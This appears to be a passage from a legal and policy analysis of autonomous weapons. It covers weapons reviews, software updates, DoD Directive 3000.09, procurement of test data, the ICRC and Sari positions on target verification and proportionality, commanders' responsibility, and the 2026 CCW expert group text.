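The United States and Israel have not joined the Protocol, so Article 36 binds them only if it has become customary law, which applies to states regardless of which treaties they have signed. One argument for customary status is based on the Protocol's very large number of parties and on an 1868 declaration that already contained a review duty. Buchan objects that most parties apparently don't carry out the reviews, and that the two non-parties known to do so, the United States and Israel, have not accepted that custom requires them. The United States reviews weapons as a matter of policy and expressly denies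 that Article 36 reflects customary law. Israel calls reviews the best way to ensure that it uses only lawful weapons, but does not call them a customary duty.

The ICRC finds another basis for requiring weapons reviews in the Geneva Conventions' obligation to respect humanitarian law and ensure respect for it. Buchan agrees that this obligation requires a state to review a weapon before fielding it. This duty is narrower than the one in Article 36 because it excludes study and development and covers only humanitarian law. Buchan's argument is persuasive, since a state can hardly ensure respect for the law with a weapon whose legality it has never examined. The United States already conducts reviews, so the dispute mainly affects whether it could lawfully stop.

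The United States reviews weapons and weapon systems but not other "means" of warfare, a term that covers equipment with a direct effect on a force's ability to attack. Buchan thinks this term includes the target-recommendation systems Lavender and Gospel, because they help people find targets, even though a person makes the final decision. Navigation software would not count. On this reading, a party to the Protocol would have to review target-recommendation systems, but American policy might leave them out.

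### Updates and learning in use

Article 36 applies to "new" weapons, and software makes it hard to say when a weapon is new. Buchan argues that an existing weapon needs another review only after a material change. It would be a material change to modify software that defends a state's own networks so that it attacks the enemy's, but not to make a drone lighter to save fuel. Australia takes a broader view and has extended its reviews of autonomous weapons to their whole lifecycle, including their time in service.

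A retrained neural network does not fit easily into Buchan's examples. Its purpose is the same, but the weapon may now strike things it used to ignore. Reading a description of the update is not enough to tell whether this change is material. It would be sensible to retest the weapon after every update that could affect the trigger, and to repeat the legal review if it now strikes different things or strikes under different conditions.

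Testers can retest updated software more cheaply by replaying old sensor recordings through it. If the old version passed 3,000 lorries without an error, the new one can process the same 3,000 recordings in a few hours. But a munition that scores an object differently may also fly differently, and the recordings do not show what its sensor would have detected on the new path. If developers trained the new version on those recordings, testers need a fresh set.

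A weapon that learns during use is harder to test and review, because its software changes without anyone releasing an update. An army can avoid this by freezing the software before each mission and using the data it records only to train a later version, which then goes through the tests. If the weapon must keep learning during an attack, neither the trials nor the review can cover the version of the software that will select the target.

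### The American directive on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's main rules on these weapons are in Directive 3000.09, which it first issued in 2012 and last reissued publicly on 25 January 2023. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) still treated the 2023 version as current in March 2026. In June, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no new text appears to have been published by early December. The Pentagon must notify Congress's defence committees of any change within 30 days, but it could do so without publishing the text.

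The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires verification, which checks that a system matches its specifications, and validation, which checks that it does what its users need. Developmental and operational tests must be realistic and include an enemy who adapts. Testers must look for unexpected behaviour and confirm that developers can quickly reprogram AI systems on new data. Any change to a weapon after its initial operational tests requires further testing to check that critical safety features still work. The responsible service must also watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings that call for more tests.

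The directive sets no maximum error rate. Instead, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, so two services could judge the same weapon quite differently.

Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research joins them before development, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them before fielding. Before development, the officials check that the design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and keeps attacks within the time and area the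 commander intends. Before fielding, they check the test results, the training and the completed legal review. A modified weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, targets or intended surroundings differ substantially from those of the approved version.

The valley munition would need this approval. A ship's missile defence with a supervising sailor would not, because the Department of Defense exempts supervised systems that protect crewed platforms and bases by striking objects such as missiles. A Patriot battery defending a base would probably be exempt too, even though Patriot errors killed three airmen in 2003. Exempt weapons must still pass the ordinary tests and legal review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior approval if there is an urgent military need, but a recent law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver.

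### Pressure to approve weapons faster

The Pentagon's written rules don't show how thoroughly it tests. In February 2026 its independent test office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes on one fast-track route, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), which drew on a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's watchdog. In October the GAO reported on 10 military AI projects, and officials on three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Such monitoring is how an army would learn that a weapon no longer performs as it did in its trials. However, the sample was small, some of the projects were at an early stage, and the survey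 concerned the Pentagon's general AI guidelines, not Directive 3000.09.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo in September to speed up approval of anti-drone weapons. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that lawyers should finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need. Officials must use test results that another service has already accepted, and may grant interim approval when testing points to low or manageable risk. Once a weapon has passed a safety review for a particular use, the services may review it again only if a significant change has made it riskier. Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the memo in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*), so some details may have changed.

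Much of this is reasonable, since a base without defences is also at risk and people learn nothing from repeating an identical test. The danger is in treating two places as the same use. Trials at a remote desert base are little guide to the weapon's effects at a base beside a flying club, even if the weapon and the enemy drones are identical. Jack Shanahan, who founded the Pentagon's Project Maven, told Breaking Defense in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* that "speed without proper test and evaluation is a catastrophe waiting to happen". He was speaking about the June memorandum, though he thought it emphasised the right things about testing.

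### Contracts and access to test data

An army that buys a munition from a company may not have the evidence it needs to review the weapon, and it has much less power to demand that evidence after paying. Suppose the seller reports 99% accuracy but treats its test images as a trade secret. The army cannot tell whether the images included any harvesters, how many landscapes they came from, or how many earlier versions failed before this one passed.

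During procurement, states specify how people and machines will interact, conduct legal reviews and check that a system is safe and reliable, as SIPRI (2026) explained to the CCW group. In the summary of its report *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), SIPRI concludes that states' legal duties and policy commitments require buyers to keep an independent capacity to test suppliers' claims. It also recommends using contracts to secure information from suppliers while they design and improve a system. SIPRI found it difficult to establish how far states do any of this.

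A contract that followed the advice would give the buyer the full test results, including failures, and a description of the training data. It would let the buyer test the software on images the seller has never seen, and let investigators inspect it after a wrong strike. It would also require the seller to announce every update and wait for approval before installing it. Sellers will object that some of this exposes their designs to competitors. Testing on unseen images largely avoids that problem, because the buyer learns what the software does without seeing how it works.

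American policy is already moving towards controlling updates to AI systems. The June memorandum requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can materially modify an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The main motive seems to have been the government's dispute with Anthropic over limits on the use of its models, but the requirement would also help keep the tested version in service. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement lawyer, told Breaking Defense that she was waiting to see how the policy would be worded in a contract clause. A separate Pentagon instruction took effect in September. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, it requires software teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software with AI. These records would help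 a buyer work out which tests still apply after an update.

### Turning results into guidance for users

A test report may run to hundreds of pages, and an officer planning an attack needs perhaps one. That page should say what will trigger the weapon, what will not and what nobody has tested. For the valley munition, some invented results might translate like this:

| Trial result | Statement for the user |
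|---|---|
| No strikes in 600 independent encounters with civilian lorries on open roads by day | It should strike fewer than 1 lorry in 200. If 50 lorries pass it each hour, that could still mean one every four hours. |
| 6 strikes in 40 encounters with combine harvesters | It attacks some harvesters. Do not use it where they may be working. |
| 17 misses in 20 encounters with tanks whose engines were cold | It will ignore most tanks that have been parked for hours. |
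| 7 strikes on 10 heated decoys | The enemy can draw it to a place of their choosing. Check for civilians near likely decoys. |
| No trials in snow or in towns | Nobody knows what it will attack there. Do not use it. |

The figure for lorries comes from the 3/n rule, because reporting only "0 errors" would have misled the officer. "Not tested" also needs to look clearly different from "tested and safe", since a reader could take a blank space to mean either.

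Wood's objection that a full list of relevant factors would be too long to use also applies here. Staff can shorten the page for each operation by listing only the objects common in that district, which might mean leaving out fishing boats. They should keep the untested conditions, which a confident user is most likely to forget. Any conditions from the legal review should go on the same page, so that an officer doesn't find "works at night" in one document and "daylight only" in another.

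Users can help write the page because they may know, for example, that farmers in the valley harvest at night. SIPRI points out that involving users in procurement also helps them understand the system. In December 2025, the GAO found that Pentagon test policies were not fully consistent with leading practices, which include involving testers early and collecting users' feedback repeatedly. The page also needs the software's version number. After testers check an update, they can issue a new page with the changes marked. Until then, the army should keep the old software in the munition.

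## What the law requires a commander to foresee

An officer who has read the one-page guide to the valley munition knows roughly what will set it off, but must still decide whether launching it over this road this afternoon would be lawful. Apart from the rules on mines, humanitarian law has no rules specific to autonomous weapons, so the officer must apply the general rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions. All three require someone to judge a target before an attack, but the officer cannot inspect a vehicle that will turn onto the road forty minutes after launch.

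### What each rule requires people to know

| Rule | What someone must know | Who | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Whether the weapon will strike a lawful target | Whoever plans, decides on or carries out the attack | Before the strike, and the answer must still hold when it happens |
| Proportionality | How much civilian harm to expect, and what concrete military advantage | Whoever plans, decides on or launches the attack | Before launch, for the circumstances of the strike |
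| Precautions | Which practicable steps would confirm the target and reduce civilian harm | Whoever plans or decides on the attack, and anyone able to cancel it | From planning until the strike |

The British military manual now applies the precautions in Additional Protocol I to anyone with discretion over how an attack happens, from a commander-in-chief to a single soldier who opens fire on their own initiative. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) recounts that Switzerland and Austria once argued that only senior commanders could realistically take these precautions. The officer who chose the road and the hour clearly has these duties, but an engineer who set the munition's threshold two years earlier probably does not, because the engineer planned no particular attack.

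Proportionality requires the most information. Expected harm includes any reasonably foreseeable indirect effects, however distant or delayed. If a strike beside the road could cut a cable and leave a hospital without power the next day, the officer has to count that harm. The military advantage also depends on timing, since destroying a tank on its way to a contested bridge matters more than destroying it after the battle. According to the ICRC, a user can assess several strikes as part of one larger attack only if they are connected, as when loitering munitions hit the radars of a single air-defence system. If the strikes are unrelated, the advantage expected from each one must justify the harm it is expected to cause.

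The law requires only feasible precautions, meaning those that are practicable in the circumstances, including military ones. States negotiating the Protocol rejected a draft that would have required attackers to "ensure" that they had correctly identified their targets. An attacker who makes a proper effort and is still wrong has therefore not necessarily broken the rule. But the effort must continue until the strike. Sari cites the British manual's example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a lawful target once the unit using it moves elsewhere.

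### The ICRC's standard of every possible strike

In a position paper first published in October 2025, the ICRC treats each strike by an autonomous weapon as a separate attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. Because no one has to make a further judgement before the weapon fires, the user must be satisfied at activation that every strike it might make would be lawful. The user must consider any person or object that might trigger the weapon, across the whole area and period in which it could strike, and allow for reasonably foreseeable changes during that time.

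The ICRC's standard requires a commander to judge each possible strike separately rather than rely on an average. Suppose the munition is equally likely to strike at any of ten points along the road. Nine are empty, and the tenth is beside a petrol station, where a strike would kill 20 people. The average is two deaths per strike, which a commander might accept for an important tank. But if 20 deaths would be excessive, the commander must exclude the petrol station from the search or not launch.

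The duty to take feasible precautions would lead to the same result, because the commander knows beforehand that the tenth point is different and can easily exclude it. This would hold even if the commander objected that the law concerns the harm an attack "may be expected to cause", and that the expected harm from one launch is two deaths, which is a possible reading of proportionality.

Customary law bans weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, which means that users cannot direct them at a specific military objective or cannot limit their effects as the law requires. The ICRC considers a weapon indiscriminate by nature if it is so opaque that its users cannot understand, predict or explain its output, because using it would be "tantamount to blind firing". The ICRC's main examples are weapons whose learned behaviour can change after launch.

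A weapon that passes this test can still be used in an indiscriminate attack. In the ICRC's view, launching a weapon against a type of troop carrier would be indiscriminate if civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it, or if the attacker didn't know what else might trigger it in that place. An officer who never found out whether combine harvesters set off the munition would have broken the rule at launch, even if the munition hit a tank.

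The ICRC compares what the user of an autonomous weapon should know with what a pilot should know about a guided bomb, for example that smoke can interfere with laser guidance. The user should know what the weapon's sensors measure, how darkness or weather affects them and how the enemy might deceive them.

The ICRC is less convincing about complex swarms. It doubts that a commander could reasonably anticipate their effects, partly because a commander could know their behaviour only as probabilities. The same is true of artillery, since gunners know only roughly where a shell will land. It matters more whether the commander knows the probabilities for the place of the attack. Gunners have fired enough shells to know how widely they scatter, but a swarm whose members react to one another may behave in ways that no trial produced.

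A requirement to foresee "every possible strike" would, if read literally, rule out any weapon with a sensor that can fail. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) instead asks for a reasonable degree of certainty. A 2025 draft from the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons (the CCW GGE on LAWS) would require only that users can "adequately" anticipate and control the effects. Neither gives a figure for how unlikely a wrong strike must be.

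### Verifying a target in stages

Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, starts with how armies choose targets. In NATO's procedure, political leaders approve the kinds of target that planners may consider. Analysts then find candidates and build a file on each, other staff check the intelligence, and reviewers decide whether each candidate is a lawful target. Commanders rank and approve those that remain. Just before the strike, the crew confirm that they have the listed target. Each stage removes candidates. When time is short, the same steps may take minutes.

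On this account, no weapon selects a target entirely by itself. People limited the possible targets to armoured vehicles, then to one road and one hour. The munition then selected a single hot shape from whatever was on the road.

Sari divides the duty to verify a target into four parts. Someone or something must gather information, judge its reliability, classify the target in law, and confirm that the object about to be hit is the one that was classified. People can do all four before launch if a commander has already chosen a particular target. But if the weapon chooses the target, people can classify only a category of targets in advance. Sari writes in an article for the Lieber Institute that knowing rocket launchers are lawful targets does not show that the object a sensor has detected is a launcher rather than an ice-cream van. That can be confirmed only after the object is detected,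 so the duty continues after activation.

How much of the target verification a weapon does depends on its design. The Harpy searches for hostile radars by their emissions and breaks off if the radar stops transmitting. It does little of the verification, because the feature it detects is close to the one that makes the object a lawful target. Sari contrasts it with a weapon modelled on the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb that learns what types of target look like. Pilots normally assign each bomb a target, but Sari imagines sending such a weapon to look for air-defence vehicles and self-propelled guns in unknown positions. It would have to recognise them by learned features that stand in for the legally relevant ones, rank them, and track the one it selected until impact. If it also adjusted its own target profile, it would be partly changing the legal classification that people had approved.

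Sari finds nothing in the Protocol that requires a person to perform any of the four parts. A machine may perform them if it meets the standard the law sets for people. But attackers must do everything feasible, so they must use a human check if it is practicable and more reliable, other things being equal. If waiting for a person would defeat the purpose of the attack, and the machine is good enough, Sari would allow the machine to perform all four parts.

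Proportionality is harder to delegate to a weapon, because nobody can weigh civilian harm against military advantage until there is a particular target in a particular place. The weapon then has three options. It can send its data to a person and wait, which takes time. It can make the assessment itself, which Sari accepts is beyond current systems. Or it can call off the attack whenever it detects a possible problem. This last option is the least technically demanding, but a weapon that applied it consistently would have to call off attacks on a tank parked against a farmer's barn as well as one beside a school, because damage to civilian property also counts.

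### Whether people can verify in advance

Sari argues that the ICRC's position implies that every autonomous weapon is unlawful. If only people may make legal determinations, and the final one can be made only after the weapon is activated, no such weapon could comply with the law. The ICRC does not accept that conclusion, since it wants to ban some of these weapons and restrict the rest.

The ICRC could reply that people can verify everything in a set without seeing its members one by one. For example, a captain far from any air route who knows that only a missile comes in just above the waves at 1 km per second has in effect already classified whatever will trigger the ship's defence. This reply works only where everything that could trigger the weapon is a lawful target, but those are roughly the conditions in which the ICRC would allow its use. The ICRC also partly exempts objects that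 are military by nature from its objection to classifying targets in advance. Sari's shorter article omits this exemption when it accuses the ICRC of inconsistency.

Sari's argument about time is stronger. The ICRC itself insists that attackers keep collecting and analysing information during an attack, as far as feasible. If the attack begins when the weapon is activated and nobody is supervising, only the weapon can collect and analyse that information.

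It is also unclear how certain an attacker must be that a target is lawful. Sari finds different standards in national military manuals. Norway allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, France and Spain require "reasonable certainty", and the United Kingdom gives the target the benefit of the doubt only where the doubt is substantial. The United States requires a good-faith belief based on more than speculation. Sari thinks a fixed threshold is a mistake, because the certainty required should depend on the military stakes and on the harm a misidentification would do.

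Whether the drone that searched for tanks among lorries meets such standards could depend on the number of lorries. In the original example, with 50 lorries an hour, 49% of its hits were tanks, so a typical strike would fail even Norway's test. With two lorries an hour, the same drone's share rose to 96%, which might pass all the tests.

This is a problem for Sari's suggestion that a weapon can comply with the rule on doubt by holding fire when its confidence in a match is too low. The drone would assign a given lorry the same confidence score on either road. Somebody who knows the traffic has to judge how likely a match on that road is to be a real target, usually before launch. Sari's analysis therefore supports several of the ICRC's limits on area and time, even though Sari rejects the argument behind them.

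### Existing law and an added standard of human control

Like Russia, the United States opposes new binding rules because it considers existing law sufficient. Türkiye's delegate similarly said on the last day of the September 2026 talks that references to control and human judgement in the group's report set no legal standards beyond existing humanitarian law and did not require constant direct control, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. Some delegations had also complained that the idea of human control was vague and that no existing rule clearly contained it.

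This view is attractive because the general rules apply to every weapon, so they do not go out of date when the technology changes, and they already forbid the attacks that people fear. Earlier drafting also gives it some support. In January 2026, Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* described how the chair had moved human judgement and control from the draft's section on existing law to its section on obligations specific to these weapons. But that move can equally support the conclusion that states need to add to existing law.

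This stems from an older disagreement about what humanitarian law regulates. In a SIPRI study, Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) describe two readings. On one, the law regulates only effects, so an army may use any mix of people and machines as long as the expected and actual results are lawful. On the other, it also requires people to make certain judgements. Boulanin and colleagues found that the law does not specify in general how much human involvement it requires.

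The ICRC holds the second reading. It cites the Protocol, which addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and the 2019 agreement among CCW states that human judgement is essential for complying with the law. Sari replies that a person can be bound by a duty and still use a machine to carry it out. The ICRC also argues that even states that accept the existing rules disagree about what limits follow from them, so an officer told only that existing law is enough would still not know whether to launch.

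The second argument seems better. For most weapons, the two readings lead to the same result, because a commander who cannot foresee a weapon's effects has no basis for expecting them to be lawful. The results differ when a machine demonstrably makes better judgements than the people available. The commander may then leave the judgement to the machine, and perhaps should, if only effects matter, but not if the law requires human judgement for its own sake.

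### Whether an unexplained process can discriminate

In a 2026 article for the Lieber Institute, William Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, asks whether an AI process can count as discriminating if nobody can explain its outcome. He worries that a system may give right answers in tests for the wrong reasons, and that the same reasoning may later produce a disastrous answer. Linking several systems could make this worse, because people might be able to explain each system but not their combined result.

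Boothby gives no firm answer, but he expects states to treat trust as a matter of degree and to require more of it where mistakes would be worse. A decision to use nuclear weapons might need a trust score of ten out of ten, and other uses of force a high score. He accepts that people also make mistakes, but says others can usually find out what went wrong and learn from it, which may be impossible with an AI system.

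The treaty rule on indiscriminate attacks concerns whether an attacker can direct a weapon at a specific military objective and limit its effects. It does not mention explanation, so a system that nobody can fully explain could meet the test if its users can reliably predict what it will strike. But good trial results may not carry over to new surroundings, as with the radar networks that relied partly on the ground. An unexplained system can therefore be discriminating where conditions closely match those of thorough trials and the user can keep the weapon within them. Outside those conditions, users who cannot explain the system usually cannot predict what it will strike either.

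The ICRC's proposed ban is stricter because it would require explanation as well as prediction. How strict it is depends largely on what must be explained. A captain can explain that the ship's gun fired because something was approaching at 1 km per second, even if nobody can say how each number in the software contributed. That explanation should be enough for the captain's purposes.

### A ship in open sea and a bus on a road

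UNIDIR's *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis* (2026) gives states air, land and naval scenarios with questions about how the law applies. Two simpler cases are enough to show where the positions above agree and differ. In the first, a ship in open sea turns on its missile defence. In the second, a weapon searches the valley road for a model of bus that the enemy uses to carry soldiers. Between those trips, each bus carries ordinary passengers.

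| Part of verification | Missile approaching the ship | Bus on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Radar measures speed, height and course | A camera records the bus but not who is inside |
| Judging reliability | The crew know what else is nearby | It depends on the age of the last report of soldiers boarding |
| Classifying the target in law | A missile attacking the ship is always a lawful target | The bus is a lawful target only while its use makes it one |
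| Confirming the actual target | The system can do this from speed and course | Someone has to know who is aboard now |

The ship's defence meets the requirements of every view. The captain can judge all its likely strikes beforehand, as the ICRC requires, because almost anything that could trigger it would be a missile. Interceptors and debris would fall into empty water, though the crew must still watch for passing ships and aircraft. Sari's test does not require a person to approve each shot, because a sailor with a second and a half to think would add little. The software's opacity matters little, provided that the navy has tested it in similar conditions.

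The captain's judgement holds only for that stretch of sea. If the ship enters a strait below a busy air route three weeks later with the system still in automatic mode, many more things could trigger it by mistake. Treating activation as a single moment is a weak approach for a system that stays on for weeks, because the captain needs to make the judgement again whenever the surroundings change.

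The bus is an unsuitable target, on every view, for a weapon that only recognises the model. Suppose each bus makes a one-hour round trip, with soldiers aboard for the first 20 minutes and civilians for the other 40. Even if the weapon recognised the model perfectly, a strike at a random moment would hit soldiers only one time in three. The ICRC would object that the bus is not military by nature. On Sari's analysis, the weapon cannot perform the last part of verification, so it must refer the decision to a person or hold fire. Someone who thinks only effects matter would also object, because they would expect two strikes in three to hit civilians.

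Suppose instead that scouts see soldiers board one of the buses, and the officer sends the weapon after that bus. Because a person has chosen the target, the weapon may no longer count as autonomous under the CCW group's characterisation. But the law still requires the officer to consider when the soldiers will get off. If the trip takes 20 minutes, limiting the weapon to ten minutes on the stretch ahead might be enough, as long as the bus has no stops there. The officer would also have to consider whether the driver or anyone else aboard is a civilian.

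The ICRC's proposed treaty limit, which would allow only targets that are military by nature, is stricter than existing law in one respect. If the enemy had taken over every bus of that model for the day and cleared all other traffic from the road, an attacker who knew this could perhaps lawfully search for those buses under existing law, but not under the proposed limit. This seems a small drawback, because attackers rarely have such good information, and it is far easier to check whether an army programmed a weapon to attack buses than what its officers believed about the passengers.

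### Responsibility for a strike nobody predicted

The law judges commanders by the information available to them at the time, not by what investigators discover later. Sari notes that the appeals judges in the case of the Bosnian Serb leader Radovan Karadžić asked what an attacker could reasonably have believed about a target with that information. If the officer followed the guide, checked the road and set sensible limits, but a hidden fault made the munition hit a tractor, the officer has probably broken no rule.

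The defence "I could not have predicted it" is much weaker if the officer could not have predicted anything the weapon would do. On the ICRC's account, the officer then violated the law by launching it at all. An officer who knew that the munition attacked some harvesters, and launched it at harvest time anyway, cannot use this defence.

A commander can break a rule without committing a crime. The Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge, so carelessness alone is seldom enough for a conviction there. A commander who knew the munition would hit civilian lorries is far more likely to be prosecuted than one who should have checked and didn't. The careless commander might still face military discipline or charges under national law.

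Boothby writes that commanders may also assume that the weapons their state issues are lawful, within any limits set by the legal review or the instructions for use. If the guide wrongly described the munition as safe around harvesters, an officer who trusted it would have a good defence, and attention would shift to who wrote the guide and what they knew. If the guide allowed use only in daylight and the officer launched at night, the officer could not blame the reviewers. Boothby leaves open what a commander risks by using a system that the reviewers judged less than fully trustworthy.

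A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when no individual has committed a crime. The June 2026 draft of the CCW group's text, which Sari cites, said that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". A state may be at fault because it issued a weapon whose effects nobody could foresee, skipped the review or failed to pass on a known false match. If the failure lay in how the state organised the work, it remains responsible even if each officer in the chain behaved reasonably.

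Nobody will be legally at fault for some mistaken strikes, because the duty to verify targets requires only feasible efforts. The same is true of strikes with shells, and a state can pay the victims' families without admitting a violation. But a mistake is harder to excuse as unforeseeable once it has happened before. If the munition destroys a tractor for reasons nobody can explain, and the army launches the same model over the same fields the next day, it is foreseeable that another tractor could be destroyed.

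Assigning responsibility also requires evidence. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac hold that using a weapon is lawful only if people can trace its operation and effects back to whoever was responsible. Otherwise, nobody can properly assess the responsibility of individuals or the state. They also note that states have not settled whether responsibility for using such a weapon lies with one person or several. With a record of the sensor image, the software version and the limits the officer entered, investigators could at least tell whether the fault lay in the search area or the target profile. Without that record, the officer and the engineers can blame each other, and a victim's family may never learn who was at fault.

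## The rules states have drafted, and where they disagree

Humanitarian law requires the officer to limit civilian harm, but it does not specify what the officer must learn about the munition before using it, or how long it may search for a target. States have tried to write some of this down. Between 2024 and 2026, the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts spent 30 days of formal meetings on a list of "elements" for a possible agreement on autonomous weapons, and adopted the list by consensus on 4 September 2026. The elements are not binding, but any treaty will probably start from them.

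The wording changed a good deal before the final report. The UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026) lists working texts from December 2025 and June 2026, a draft report from 7 July, a revised draft from 3 September and the final report. Paragraph numbers moved with each deletion. A limit on what a weapon may change about its own mission was apparently paragraph 37(d) on the last Thursday and 36(d) by Friday.

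### Effects a user can anticipate and limit

The CCW GGE on LAWS text of December 2025 would prohibit using a lethal autonomous weapon if its effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires in the circumstances. Anticipating and limiting are separate tasks. In the invented trials, the valley munition attacked 6 of 40 combine harvesters, or 15%. If three harvesters are due to cross the road during the search, the chance that it attacks at least one is 1 − 0.85³, or about 39%. An officer with these figures can anticipate the effects fairly well but still has to limit them, for instance by launching after the harvesters have gone in for the day. An officer without the figures might choose the same hour by luck, limiting the effects without having anticipated them.

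This prohibition seems to have stayed in the text through the final week. It was paragraph 32 of the July draft, and the ICRC called it essential. One delegation praised the prohibitions in paragraphs 31 to 33 of a revised draft, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. Hours before the adoption, Türkiye's delegate still listed paragraph 32 among the provisions that use the word "must".

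Because the prohibition refers back to humanitarian law, it adds little for a commander who already obeys the rule against indiscriminate attacks. The ICRC itself describes it as a way of putting that rule into practice. A single sentence that makes a user's foresight a condition of using the weapon is still useful, and Russia and the United States have both accepted some form of it. Without it, a lawyer has to derive the condition from several treaty articles and persuade others that the derivation is correct.

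The December text also lists measures that states "should" take. They should ensure that a person assesses the legal obligations. They should restrict the weapon's types of target, the duration and area of its operation, and the number of engagements, so that those responsible can adequately anticipate and control its effects. They should also ensure that the weapon does not significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, including through learning in real time, and that users can deactivate it in time or it has a mechanism that destroys or disables it. Before deployment, states should test the weapon, train its users, review major modifications and take steps against automation bias.

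The text sets no numerical limits for any of these measures, such as a maximum search time or area, or an acceptable probability of a wrong strike. That is probably unavoidable in a text meant to cover both a ship's gun and a loitering munition, but it means each military has to make most of the hard judgements itself.

### What changed before the adoption

The July draft went further than the December text. According to the ICRC, paragraph 39(c) of the July draft required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability in how a weapon operates. None of those words appears in the December text or, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), in the adopted one. The table shows these and other changes side by side.

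| Subject | Earlier wording | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| How the weapon operates | Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable (July) | None of the four terms |
| Understanding | States ensure that people understand its capabilities, limitations and effects (December) | States ensure that people can understand its use and effects |
| The role of people | "Human judgement and control" (December) | "Control and human judgement" |
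| Design and development | States take the rules into account in both (December) | No reference to either |
| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" (December) | No reference |
| Applicable law | International law, "in particular IHL" (December) | Humanitarian law only, or, as the chair put it, international law "applicable in armed conflict" |

A United Nations (2026) transcript shows that the four terms were still in the revised draft that Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, presented on the morning of 3 September. He acknowledged that some delegations did not think the terms were agreed in humanitarian law or had a shared meaning, and he had added explanations to address this. The group adopted the report the following night without the terms. Human Rights Watch says that Russia and the United States were among the states that weakened the text by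 insisting on changes to widely supported provisions, but it does not say who asked for which deletion.

The objection had some merit. According to the ICRC's summary, the July draft asked for weapons to be "adequately" predictable and reliable. When the chair presented one revision, he said that he had removed "adequately" because it was ambiguous, and that he had extended the requirement to a weapon's effects as well as its operation, according to another United Nations transcript. But without a qualifier the requirement looks absolute, and no weapon with a sensor is perfectly predictable. Singapore's delegate noted that several delegations, including the United Arab Emirates, kept asking what standard the paragraph set, according to the United Nations record. A fixed standard would have been hard to write, because a false-match rate that is harmless in open sea can be disastrous at a crossroads.

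Losing "explainability" probably matters least to a user. As Wood argued, a crew can use a missile defence safely if it knows when the system works and when it doesn't. Losing predictability matters more, because the remaining prohibition concerns effects, and a commander can sometimes control the effects of a poorly understood weapon by sending it only over empty ground. A requirement that the weapon itself be predictable would have applied earlier, to engineers and buyers, who have months to run trials. Without it, more of the burden falls on an officer who has only hours to assess the weapon.

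Traceability would have helped with investigations after a strike. The December text calls for states to investigate incidents that may involve violations, but an army can't do this thoroughly without records of what the weapon did.

### "Are understood" and "can be understood"

On 3 September, the chair, In den Bosch, told delegates that the draft would ensure that the system "can be understood" rather than that it is understood, because an understanding is difficult to ensure. When he presented the adopted report the following week, he said this requirement underpinned all the measures on testing, training and other risks during a weapon's life.

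The change is partly just realistic, because a state cannot guarantee what an officer understands, but it makes a difference when something goes wrong. Suppose the maker of the valley munition writes an accurate 200-page manual with the harvester results on page 140, and nobody gives it to the officer. People can understand the munition by reading the manual, but the officer does not understand it. The army would have failed the December wording but could argue that it had met the adopted one.

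Other provisions would partly address this. The December text included guidance and training for operators, and the chair described measures at various stages of a weapon's life. But an army can give a training course without checking whether anyone learned from it. A better compromise would have been to require states to test their users' understanding, for example with the recordings of twenty kinds of object described earlier. States could meet that requirement even though they cannot ensure that every officer remembers the answers.

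### Control over the weapon or over its effects

Delegations argued for days about reversing the order of "human judgement and control". Israel's delegate said that the older phrase was easily read as meaning continuous human control over the weapon, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript from earlier that week. In Israel's view, people can also exercise judgement through a system's design, its operational parameters and mission planning. The United Kingdom also supported the new order. It considered human judgement critical but regarded human mechanisms as only one part of the controls that compliance may require.

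Opponents worried that the word "human" would no longer apply to "control". Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to apply "human" to both nouns. Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the new wording because the paragraph made clear that people exercise the control. Bangladesh warned that human involvement could become "merely remote or procedural" if indirect control was enough.

Israel's list shows why that worry is reasonable. An engineer who sets a target profile exercises judgement about tanks in general, but knows nothing about the valley or its harvesters. If design decisions alone could satisfy the requirement, nobody would have to consider the particular place and time of an attack. But Israel also listed mission planning and activation, and an officer who does these properly has to consider both.

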